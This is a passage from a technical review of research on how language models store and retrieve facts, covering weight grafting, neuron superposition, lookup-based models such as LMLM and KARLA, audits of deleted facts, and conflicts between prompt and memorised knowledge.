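Replacing a vector also discards everything that earlier layers put into it. If the answer changes, the researcher can't tell whether the layer in question extracted the fact or merely passed it along. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, avoid this by exchanging weights. They begin with two copies of a model, the original and one that they have trained further (finetuned) on new facts. For each component of the network, they choose which copy's weights to use:

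weight used = original + γ · (finetuned − original)

where γ is either 0 or 1. They can also change γ from one token to the next, so that the finetuned weights are active while the network processes a name and the original ones are active for the rest of the sentence. The swapped-in component works on whatever the earlier layers actually computed. The original model is a natural twin for the comparison.

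Nief and colleagues used the models Gemma, Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. The main set of facts was about real actors in invented films. Each model was trained on about 1,000 of these facts, with roughly ten texts per fact. It then had to complete a sentence that named one actor and stopped just before the co-star's name. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely.

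Using finetuned weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the last word of the prompt, recovered nearly all of the finetuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. For some facts, one of the two positions was enough. With finetuned weights at the last word alone, Gemma got 53% right, compared with 100% for the fully finetuned model. With finetuned weights at the actor's name alone, GPT-2 XL got 28%.

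Nief and colleagues conclude that a newly learned fact can reach the answer by two pathways. In *enrichment*, the model might add "Tárnok" to the vector at Varga's name, and attention would later carry it to the end of the sentence. In *recall*, the vector might only identify her, and layers working on the words "born in" would supply the town just before the model outputs it. Some facts need both pathways, and others can use either.

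The same weights process every token, however, so these results show more clearly at which token the model retrieves a fact than which weights store it. To narrow down the weights, Nief and colleagues used the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns that Werner Herzog starred with Nicolas Cage doesn't thereby learn that Cage starred with Herzog. They trained one model on both directions and another on only one. The second model had already learned how to answer such questions but lacked the reversed facts. They then moved individual components from the first model to the second at the last word of the prompt.

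In Gemma and Llama 3, the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network, along with the matrices there that convert the attention heads' results into an addition to the residual stream, restored most of the accuracy. Without those attention matrices, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. For these facts at least, the weights that mattered at the last word were in much later layers than the middle ones that causal tracing identified in GPT models.

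Facts from finetuning may not be typical of facts from pretraining, which appear in more varied texts and over a much longer period. When Nief and colleagues trained more gently and mixed in ordinary text, the overall pattern was similar, but each pathway was weaker on its own. Mixing weights from two models also sometimes made the combined model favour common words such as "the", so a low score doesn't prove that the swapped-in weights lacked the fact. Grafting can still show that a set of weights is sufficient for an answer. Swapping in everything except that set can show that the answer depends on it. Grafting gives better evidence about storage than patching does because it acts on the weights themselves.

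### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Some researchers doubt that a fact can have a definite location among a network's neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes each neuron as contributing to several features of a computation, in ways that depend on the context. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern across several neurons for each concept.

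Three concepts can share two neurons, for instance, if their activation patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers can recognise A by multiplying the current pattern by A, neuron by neuron, and adding the results. This gives 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is, so a simple threshold separates A from the other two. If a researcher deletes the second neuron, A survives intact, but B and C both become (−0.5, 0). The network can then no longer tell B and C apart, even though neither concept was in the deleted neuron. If facts about Varga share neurons with cookery and tax law in this way, ablating single neurons cannot remove her birthplace cleanly.

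In 2026 several researchers argued that real networks are much tidier than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately because they often have different roles. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

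A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised feed-forward blocks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

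*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The earlier test, which covered a single model, had also left out one expert that processes every token. Including it raised the share of active neurons that the model kept from about 8% to about 18%. These measurements show how many neurons a model needs, not what each one means, so they don't test Cammarata's 90%.

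Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron appears to mix two subjects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

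This is a good answer to the claim that neurons are unintelligible, but it doesn't give each fact a separate location. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A model's recall of Varga's birthplace might similarly depend on neurons for Hungarian people, for towns near Budapest and for the word "Tárnok". A researcher could understand all of these neurons and still find none to delete that was used only for Varga.

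## Facts moved from the weights to a retrieval store

Varga's birthplace is hard to find and remove once a network has been trained, so designers can try to keep the network from learning it. The model then needs another source for the fact, usually a retrieval store. However, most models that use a store first learned their facts through ordinary training.

### Adding a store to a model that memorises

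Early systems gave the model a store and left its training objective much as it was. kNN-LM (2020) adds one to a finished model. The store pairs vectors that the model computed while reading a large body of text with the word that came next in each case. At run time, software finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and mixes their next words into the prediction:

p(word) = λ · p(word, from the neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(word, from the model)

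If the neighbours give "Tárnok" a probability of 0.8, the model gives it 0.1 and λ is 0.25, the result is 0.275.

REALM, from the same year, brought retrieval into pretraining. It trained a search component together with a BERT model that fills in missing words, so the search component learned to find passages that help fill the gaps. RETRO (2022) searched once every 64 tokens and fed the passages it found into the network through extra attention layers. With a large enough store, RETRO could match bigger models without one.

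None of these methods stops the network from learning facts from its training text. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Memory³* that the underlying model still supplies most of the knowledge in a typical retrieval system. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, tested for this by counting correct answers when the search returned the wrong material. Given randomly chosen irrelevant sources, Qwen2 correctly answered 26% of questions about images, and 45% after finetuning on the same kind of question. They attribute the rise to memorisation, but the answers were colours, shapes, numbers, or yes and no, so the finetuned model may have become better at guessing.

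*To Memorize or to Retrieve* measured how much a store adds to models that have already trained on a great deal of text. The researchers trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens from one web collection, then gave them five retrieved passages with each test question. They fitted this formula to the loss on the correct answer:

loss = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D / 10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

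Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. P is the loss without retrieval, and everything after the minus sign is the reduction from retrieval. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, δ was about 0.6, so a model a tenth of the size with the same amount of training per weight gains about four times as much from retrieval (10^0.6). Small and lightly trained models gained more on seven of the nine tests.

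Accuracy on multiple-choice questions showed the opposite pattern, with larger and longer-trained models gaining more. In the small models, a retrieved passage often seems to have made the right answer more probable, but still not more probable than the wrong options.

A fairly small store, with one token per weight, typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. The researchers also filled some stores with text the models had already seen in training. For models with 728 million weights or more, these stores still gave 72–92% of the gain from unseen text. A model evidently can't always use the text it trained on, although the study can't show whether the missing information was absent from the weights or just hard to recall. The study also doesn't show what happens when designers try to keep facts out of the weights, because all its models trained in the ordinary way.

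### The limits of the weights

The strongest theoretical argument for a store is that weights have limited room. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares memorising facts with looking them up. The later version, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory for Large Language Models* (2026), states that a model's number of weights limits how many facts it can memorise, while a model with a lookup tool can recall an unlimited number using a simple circuit.

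A counting argument shows why there must be a limit. If K people could each come from any of V towns, there are V^K possible lists of birthplaces. A network whose weights hold B bits of information can be in at most 2^B different states, and it needs a different state for each list. Therefore

K ≤ B / log₂ V

A model with 382 million weights can hold 764 million bits, at the earlier estimate of two bits per weight. Choosing among 1,024 equally likely towns takes 10 bits, so the model could store at most about 76 million birthplaces, and only if its weights held nothing else. A model that looks birthplaces up only has to copy the name into a query and the reply into its answer, and it can use the same circuit however many people the store lists.

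Yang and colleagues add an argument from cost. They compare ways of storing a piece of knowledge by the computation it takes to write it once and then read it n times:

total cost = cost of writing + n · cost of reading

Training a fact into a model's weights takes a lot of compute, but recalling it afterwards takes little. Storing the fact as plain text takes almost no compute, but the model has to process the text again each time it uses it. Yang and colleagues calculate that, for their own model of 2.4 billion weights, keeping knowledge in the weights takes the least total compute only if the knowledge is used more than about 13,400 times in the model's lifetime. Plain text takes the least for knowledge used less than about once every two model lifetimes, and a precomputed format of their own takes the least in between.

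By this calculation, hardly any designer would choose to train Varga's birthplace into a network. But the calculation plays no part in gradient descent. The capacity limit doesn't determine which facts a network stores either, so a network too small to store every engineer's birthplace can still store hers.

### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues designed the Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM, originally "Large Memory") to keep specific facts out of its weights from the start of pretraining. The method has four steps.

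The first step is to mark each fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Ilse Varga, birthplace) → Tárnok. GPT-4o annotated a small set of passages. Because it could read a whole passage at once, it sometimes wrote queries that depended on later sentences, which a model writing from left to right could not have produced. To remove these, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a smaller model on the annotations and discarded the lookups whose queries that model predicted least accurately. They then trained another small model on the cleaned examples and used it to annotate the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million triplets.

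The second step inserts the lookups into the text. A sentence about Varga becomes:

Ilse Varga was born in [look up: Ilse Varga, birthplace → Tárnok] Tárnok.

The third step is training with loss masking. The loss is the usual sum of −log p, but it omits the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup. The query remains in the loss, so the model learns when to start a lookup and what query to write.

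In the fourth step, at run time, the model writes a query and software searches the database for the entry closest in meaning. A query for "place of birth" can therefore find an entry filed under "birthplace". If no entry is similar enough, the software returns "unknown". The model then continues writing with the reply in its context.

Masking covers only the first "Tárnok" in the example, so the model still trains to predict the second. By then the word is already in the context, so a model that has learned to copy predicts it well, and the pressure to memorise it almost disappears. Copying helps with every annotated fact in the corpus, while memorising "Tárnok" helps only with Varga, so the model should learn to copy long before it has seen her name often enough to memorise anything.

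Training still puts some pressure on the model to memorise facts. Until the model learns to copy, the second "Tárnok" trains the weights much like any other word. The annotator can also miss a fact, and the model trains on the whole corpus eight times. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman and colleagues remove the second copy, so the value appears only once, between two markers, and the loss excludes it. They also mark freely worded stretches of text instead of triplets, which gives about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, compared with about 145 million for their rebuilt version of LMLM. But like LMLM, Co-LMLM can mask only the facts its annotator finds.

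Looking up facts makes small models much more accurate. Zhao and colleagues had models write 100 short biographies and scored them with FactScore, which splits each text into single claims and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. Their LMLM with 382 million weights scored 31.9, while a standard model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, scored 14.0. Llama 2, with about 18 times as many weights, scored 34.0.

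### Switching the lookup off

The high scores show that the model uses its store. To see what the weights hold, both groups also tested their models with the lookup disabled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on T-REx, a set of statements that the model must complete with a missing fact.

| Model | Standard model | Lookup on | Lookup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 355M weights | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
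| LMLM, 382M weights | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, Wikipedia | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M, web text | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

Zhao et al. and Feldman et al. both cite the drop when the lookup is off as evidence that the facts are in the store. The comparison with the standard models is better evidence, because a model can depend on its lookup for other reasons. All four lookup models recall less than their standard counterparts, by 8.5 to 18.9 points, so masking seems to keep some facts out of the weights, or at least to make them harder to recall from there.

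The 382-million-weight LMLM still keeps about three-quarters of the standard model's score. Some of this must come from guessing. For example, one T-REx statement reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ...", and the model gets credit if "actor" is among its next five words. Comparing it with the standard model doesn't show how much is guessing, because the standard model trained on the same facts. Measuring that would require the kind of twin described earlier, trained without those facts.

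The other tests are less useful here. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, Co-LMLM scored 13.5% with its lookup off, and the standard model scored 16.2%. A small model stores so few of these facts that masking can remove little. On FactScore, Co-LMLM with its lookup off scored higher than the standard model (18.7 against 10.0), perhaps because it generated safer claims.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the loss on the returned values during training on facts about invented authors. It fell quickly in ordinary training but stayed high with masking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with masking the model was never trained to write a value at that point in a lookup. The loss there could stay high even if the model could produce the fact in an ordinary sentence.

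Zhao and colleagues used a better baseline in a deletion test with the same invented authors. They deleted the database entries for 5% of the authors and compared the model with one that had never trained on those authors. A statistical test found no significant difference. However, GPT-4o had annotated the entire dataset for this experiment, and the researchers assumed that the database covered every fact in it. Annotators miss some facts in real text, so more could end up in the weights.

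### An audit of deleted facts

An overall score can't show why a model still gives a particular deleted answer. Raeesi and Roed designed an audit to find out, and applied it in July 2026 to the released LMLM with 382 million weights. They asked each question in three conditions:

- FULL: the fact is in the database and the lookup is on.
- DEL-ON: they have deleted the fact, but the lookup is still on.
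- DEL-OFF: they have deleted the fact and switched the lookup off.

For a fact f with correct answer o, they define two quantities. Y is the model's answer in the given condition:

L(f) = 1 if Y(DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if Y(DEL-ON) = o and Y(DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise

L counts answers the model outputs without lookup, which Raeesi and Roed call parametric leakage. R counts answers it outputs only when it can search what is left of the database. Suppose they delete Varga's birthplace from the database. If the model outputs "Tárnok" with the lookup off, L is 1. If it outputs "Tárnok" only with the lookup on, R is 1, and another entry probably supplied the town.

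To delete a fact, Raeesi and Roed deleted every entry that matched it under a list of alternative names for the person and the relation. Besides using the released database, they built twelve small ones about countries, politicians and sports, in four versions designed to make deletion easier or harder. They put each question in six forms, including direct questions, sentences to complete and questions preceded by examples. This gave 12,228 deletion tests.

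Averaged over all of them, L was 0.11%. The share of deleted facts that the model still answered correctly with the lookup on depended heavily on the database:

| Database | Contents | Correct in FULL | Correct after deletion, lookup on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54.6 million triplets | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | each fact once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
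| Collision | Base plus similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Base plus other entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

The Noise databases show how a deleted fact can still be retrieved through a related entry. Raeesi and Roed removed the entry naming Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but left one naming it as the seat of government of "Government of United States". The search found the second entry, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." On direct questions about countries, the Noise database returned the deleted answer 46% of the time.

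This is the incomplete deletion discussed earlier, and the audit's most convincing result. The table's percentages understate how incomplete it was, because the model answered only about 33% of the Noise questions correctly before the deletion. Accuracy fell to 14%, so roughly two-fifths of the original accuracy remained. Anyone who must erase Varga's birthplace would also have to look for entries that imply it, such as a list of engineers from Tárnok.

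Two features of the audit affect its exact figures. First, its software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. LMLM as Zhao and colleagues designed it returns "unknown" in that case, so the audit made it easier for a neighbouring entry to supply an answer. Second, some of those answers may be correct by luck. If Varga's nationality is missing and the search returns the entry for another Hungarian engineer, the model will correctly output "Hungarian" even though no information about her has survived.

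### How much the low leakage figure proves

Raeesi and Roed conclude that the weights behave almost as if the model had never seen the deleted facts. The 0.11% figure is too weak to support that.

The 12,228 tests cover 2,038 database facts, each asked in six ways, and many of those facts recur in several versions of a database. The 0.11% amounts to about 14 correct answers. The model also often failed with the store intact, which is a larger problem. Overall it answered only about a third to a half of the questions, and in three of the custom databases, which contain nearly a quarter of the facts, it answered almost none. If a model can't answer a question when the fact is in the store, its failure when the fact is missing is weak evidence of what the weights contain.

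The scoring behind the 0.11% also misses some correct answers. L counts an answer only if the whole output matches the correct one, so a right answer with extra words counts as wrong. The model usually returns a short value with the lookup on, which can match exactly, but tends to write more with the lookup off. When it had to continue sentences about countries in the Base database with the lookup off, none of its 100 outputs matched exactly, but on average they contained 18% of the words in the correct answers. Across all the tests, the figure comes to about 4%. Some of these words will be guesses or repeated from the question ("Mexico" in "Mexico City").

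The model was also in an unfamiliar situation. The audit kept a setting that encourages lookups, but with the lookup off, the model's queries return "unknown", a reply Zhao and colleagues say they never trained LMLM to handle. A model that has learned to get its facts from lookups may stop or ramble after one fails, whatever its weights contain. Feldman and colleagues avoided this in their own tests by blocking the markers that start a lookup, which forced Co-LMLM to answer in plain text.

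These differences probably explain much of the gap between 0.11% in the audit and 38.5% on T-REx for an LMLM of the same size. The T-REx test accepts a correct word anywhere among the first five, and many of its statements are easy to guess. The audit requires an exact answer under conditions that make one less likely. The true leakage rate is likely between the two, but neither test shows where.

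Probes or further training could narrow the range, but Raeesi and Roed used neither. The retraining test described earlier for unlearned models would suit LMLM. A researcher could delete 1,000 facts, finetune the model to answer questions about half of them in plain text, and then ask about the other half. Finetuning would teach the model to answer without a lookup, but not the facts it hadn't been shown. If the model then did better on those facts than an otherwise identical model whose training text had never contained them, they must have been in its weights. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains there and say the field needs better ways to probe for it.

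It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger models. The lookup models in the audit and the T-REx tests all have fewer than 400 million weights, and a standard model that small memorises little about obscure people anyway. A much larger model needs fewer repetitions to memorise a fact, so it could memorise more from the occasional mentions that an annotator misses.

### Adding lookup after pretraining

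Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so it would be convenient to apply the same masking to an existing one. *KARLA* does this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights. It takes facts from YAGO, a general knowledge base, and uses GPT-5 mini to write 36,929 paragraphs containing lookups. It then finetunes the models on these paragraphs, masking the values that the lookups return.

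The models learned to use the store very well. With it, the 8-billion-weight model correctly answered 80.6% of questions about obscure entities from PopQA. When every lookup failed, it answered 27.2% correctly, almost the same as before finetuning (27.3%). At the other sizes, the score with failed lookups also differed from the score before finetuning by less than 1.5 points. Masking kept finetuning from rewarding memorisation of the new paragraphs, but it removed nothing that the models had stored during pretraining.

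*KARLA* also trains its models to fall back on their weights when a lookup fails. In a tenth of the training lookups, the researchers replaced the value with a failure signal, and the model had to continue without it. This is useful when the store has gaps but poorly suited to deletion, because erasing Varga's row would cause the kind of failed lookup after which the model has learned to answer from its weights.

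Corrections work much better. The researchers took 400 entities and gave each the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might get London's population and area. Without further training, a 4-billion-weight model gave the altered answer to 96.1% of questions. The original facts about famous places must be well established in its weights, but its accuracy was nearly as high for the best-known entities (95.6%) as for the least known (97.3%), so this is leakage with very little bypass.

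The same distinction applies to search agents, which are models trained to search the web or a document collection during a task. A record of such a task contains the model's own words and the pages the search engine returned. Unless developers mask the pages, training also pushes the model to predict the facts in them. As with *KARLA*, though, masking at this stage applies only to pages the agent reads during the new training. It could help keep a recent correction to the birth register out of the weights, but a birthplace the model memorised in pretraining would still be there.

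## When the prompt and the weights disagree

Suppose the archive corrects Varga's birth register from Tárnok to Győr. A search now places "Győr" in the prompt of a model whose weights still favour "Tárnok". This is a *knowledge conflict*, a case in which two sources available to a model give different answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, take a division into three kinds from an earlier survey:

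- In a *context-memory conflict*, the prompt contradicts the weights, as it does here.
- In an *inter-context conflict*, two texts in the prompt contradict each other.
- In an *intra-memory conflict*, the weights favour different answers, and the wording of the question can decide which one the model gives.

Two texts in a prompt can conflict even when both are correct. *Who's Who* (2024) collects questions about people and things that share a name, so a question about a date of birth can have several correct answers, each from a different Wikipedia article. A search might similarly return pages about two engineers with the same name. Conflicts between texts in the prompt, called inter-context conflicts, also occur when tools return contradictory results. Most experiments, though, test conflicts between the prompt and the weights.

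### The substitution test

Researchers test whether a model answers from its prompt or its weights by putting a false statement in the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). A model that answers "London" has followed the prompt, and one that answers "Warsaw" has followed its weights. They made nearly 63,000 prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals.

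The test shows which source decided the answer to one prompt, but not where the model stores the fact or which source it should follow. A model that always follows its prompt will answer correctly about Varga's corrected register but wrongly about Poland, because the prompt about Poland is false. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, therefore score models on some datasets for keeping the memorised fact and on others for adopting the one in the prompt.

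### Why early results clashed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, ran an early version of the test with whole passages. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name. In one example, the altered passage reported that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They summarised the results with a *memorization ratio*:

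memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio leaves out the other answers, which were common in the experiments.

Longpre and colleagues' main model was a version of T5 finetuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set. On new questions, it was 27.1% if the answer had appeared somewhere in the training set, but only 1.5% if it hadn't. The ratio also rose with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it was under 15% for a model with 60 million weights and at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

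Models that Longpre and colleagues finetuned with less relevant passages relied more on memory, probably because training rewards a model for recalling an answer that the passage doesn't contain. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data reduced this reliance, because the memorised answer was then wrong. The memorisation ratio fell to 2.6% or less on every test set.

Two years later, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models usually followed the prompt. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to answer questions from memory and write a background passage supporting each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped a question if either passage failed to support its answer, or if a model changed its answer after reading its own passage.

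ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on questions about obscure and well-known entities when it was given two fluent passages contradicting its answer and none supporting it. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9%, and the highest among the eight models was 15.8%. When Xie and colleagues instead created the contradicting passages by swapping names, the same models relied on memory much more, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. They attribute the difference to the swapped passages being less coherent. Such a passage might call London the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument, a strong clue to the original answer.

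This comparison uses the same models, so it is good evidence that the kind of passage matters. But the fluent passages were also more insistent. One passage arguing that the town of Néma is the capital of France cites an official government website and describes the royal palace there. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of coherence from that of added detail or repetition.

Xie and colleagues also report a strong "confirmation bias", because models give their memorised answer much more often when the prompt contains one passage on each side than when every passage opposes it. An unbiased model would do this too, since the prompt now contains evidence for the memorised answer, and would choose that answer about half the time. On the same questions, the eight models chose it 43–65% of the time, and three of them chose it 52% of the time or less. With two passages on each side,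 the range was 54–76%, so there does seem to be a bias, but a smaller one than the original comparison suggests.

### The "Three Regimes" account

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the early results only appear to clash, because researchers had mixed up three situations:

- The model sees a single document and nothing brings up its own answer. What matters most is the quality of the document.
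- The model's own answer and a contradicting document are both in play. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
- The instructions specify which source to use. What matters most is the instructions.

On this account, the tests with swapped names and the tests with only fluent counter-evidence are both single-document cases, and they differ because swapping names makes a passage incoherent.

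Jeripity Venkata tested the account on 450 questions with five recent models. When given one false sentence, such as a wrong claim about who directed a film, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered the question before seeing the false sentence, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Familiarity also mattered more in this second condition. Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least popular subjects but 71.7% of the most popular.

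Besides having the model commit to an answer, the experiment warned it in the prompt that a new source disagreed and left its first answer in the context, so the conflict was partly between two texts. But the warning and the earlier answer were also present for obscure subjects, so the extra resistance for well-known subjects probably comes from the weights.

Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

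The evidence that coherence explains the early clash is weaker. These experiments never varied coherence, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. Recent models don't need fluent supporting evidence, since four of the five followed a bare sentence at least 94% of the time at every level of popularity. But a bare sentence contains no clues to the old answer, so incoherence may still make a model answer from its weights.

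A larger problem is that the account reduces the 2021 findings to one figure, 47% reliance on memory, and compares it with 96% reliance on the prompt in 2023. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in the same way each time, yet their ratios ranged from 1.5% to more than 50%, so coherence can't explain the range. Their experiments differed in the size of the model, the passages used to train it and whether it had learned the answers during that training. A better explanation of the clash is that the early models had learned during finetuning to answer from memory, and that incoherent passages made them more likely to do so.

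### A test of 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test on 31 models from four families. The older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, included models with up to 12 billion weights. The newer ones were Qwen3, with up to 32 billion, and Ministral-3, with up to 14 billion. For the newer families, they tested both *base* models, which have had only pretraining, and *post-trained* models, which were further trained to follow instructions or reason. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets of questions about five other kinds of fact.

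Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and how often it gave that answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model always did so more often, and 0 would mean that there was no consistent relation. The last three columns give the average change from a base model to its post-trained version, in percentage points.

| Kind of fact | Correlation with size | Qwen3 post-training | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
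|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book's author | 0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company's founder | 0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | 0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All | 0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Post-training has no consistent effect across models. On average, it made Qwen3 models follow the prompt more and Ministral-3 Instruct models follow it less. The effect also varied widely within the Qwen3 family. On questions about authors, post-training lowered reliance on memory by 59.8 points in the model with 8 billion weights but raised it by 7.2 points in the one with 14 billion.

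These models might behave differently in ordinary use. To give every model identical text, Fouilhé and colleagues left out the formatting that post-trained models normally receive in a conversation. They also cut answers off after 10 tokens, which gave the reasoning models no room to reason.

### Following the prompt for lack of an alternative

A model may follow the prompt because its weights don't contain the fact. To check, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without a false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights never named a book's author correctly. When such a model repeats a false author from the prompt, the prompt isn't overriding its weights, because the weights supply no competing answer.

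This control also affects the correlation with size, because larger models know more. In an invented example, a small model knows 10 of 100 authors and a large one knows 60. Each gives the memorised author half the time when it knows one:

small model: 0.5 × 10 / 100 = 5%

large model: 0.5 × 60 / 100 = 30%

The large model gives memorised answers six times as often, but for facts that a model has memorised, the large model is no more likely than the small one to give the memorised answer instead of the prompt's. The table suggests that a similar effect explains part of the real correlation. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights had memorised at least 85% of the capitals and official languages, and these two kinds of fact showed the weakest correlation with size. The correlation was still positive, so greater knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Counting only the facts that each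 model gave correctly without a conflict would better separate how much a model has memorised from how often it gives a memorised answer over the prompt's.

The same problem affects the "Three Regimes" experiments. Without a document, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so some of their agreement with false sentences may also reflect missing knowledge. Missing knowledge can't explain all of the agreement, since Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for nearly 99% of the most popular subjects.

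### How much the wording matters

The wording of the question changed the results more than model size or post-training did. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about the capital and varied what came after it. With the usual question and answer format, the post-trained Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights gave the memorised capital 0.0% of the time. This rose to 71.0% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

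The other wordings show that the model's weights contained the capitals. A researcher who used only the question format might have concluded that the model ignored its weights, or even that it didn't know the capitals. "Of course" probably has such a strong effect because, in ordinary text, it tends to introduce something that everyone knows. The older GPT-2 models were much less sensitive to wording, with differences of 7 to 16 points.

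Irrelevant text can also change how often a model follows the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant cell biology between the false statement and the question. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. In the smallest Ministral-3 base model, it fell by 38.8 percentage points. When they put the biology text before the false statement, so that the statement came just before the question, the Pythia model followed the prompt only 41% of the time. If the model simply tended to copy recent text, it would have followed the prompt more often when the false statement was closer to the question.

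A fluent passage in support of the false claim made all 31 models follow the prompt more, by 1 to 57 points (median 19). But in Pythia models, unrelated prose could have as large an effect, and repeating the one-sentence claim made the models follow it 85–97% of the time. A coherent passage has a more reliable effect than unrelated text, but some of that effect may come from its length or from stating the claim more than once.

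How often the training data mentions a fact is a less reliable predictor of the model's answer than it first seemed. Yu and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a memorised capital when the prompt contradicted it if the training data mentioned the country often. The pattern held in 17 of the 31 models in the later study but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Its training data may have mentioned even obscure countries often enough for it to learn their capitals well. The later study also estimated frequency from general word counts, which may not match Qwen3's training data.

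### Tasks that need the prompt, the weights or neither

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task while keeping the conflict the same. For each model, they looked for questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected another. They gave it a passage that supported its accepted answer or one that contradicted that answer, either plausibly or implausibly. For example, a model that accepted that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing might be given a passage in which many work in IT, medicine and trade. A later version of the paper adds GPT-5.2 to five smaller open models.

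Conflict between the passage and the model's answer made little difference when the task was to copy the relevant sentence from the passage, which needs no knowledge of the subject. Mistral-7B scored 76.7 with passages that supported its answer and 77.3 with plausible passages that contradicted it.

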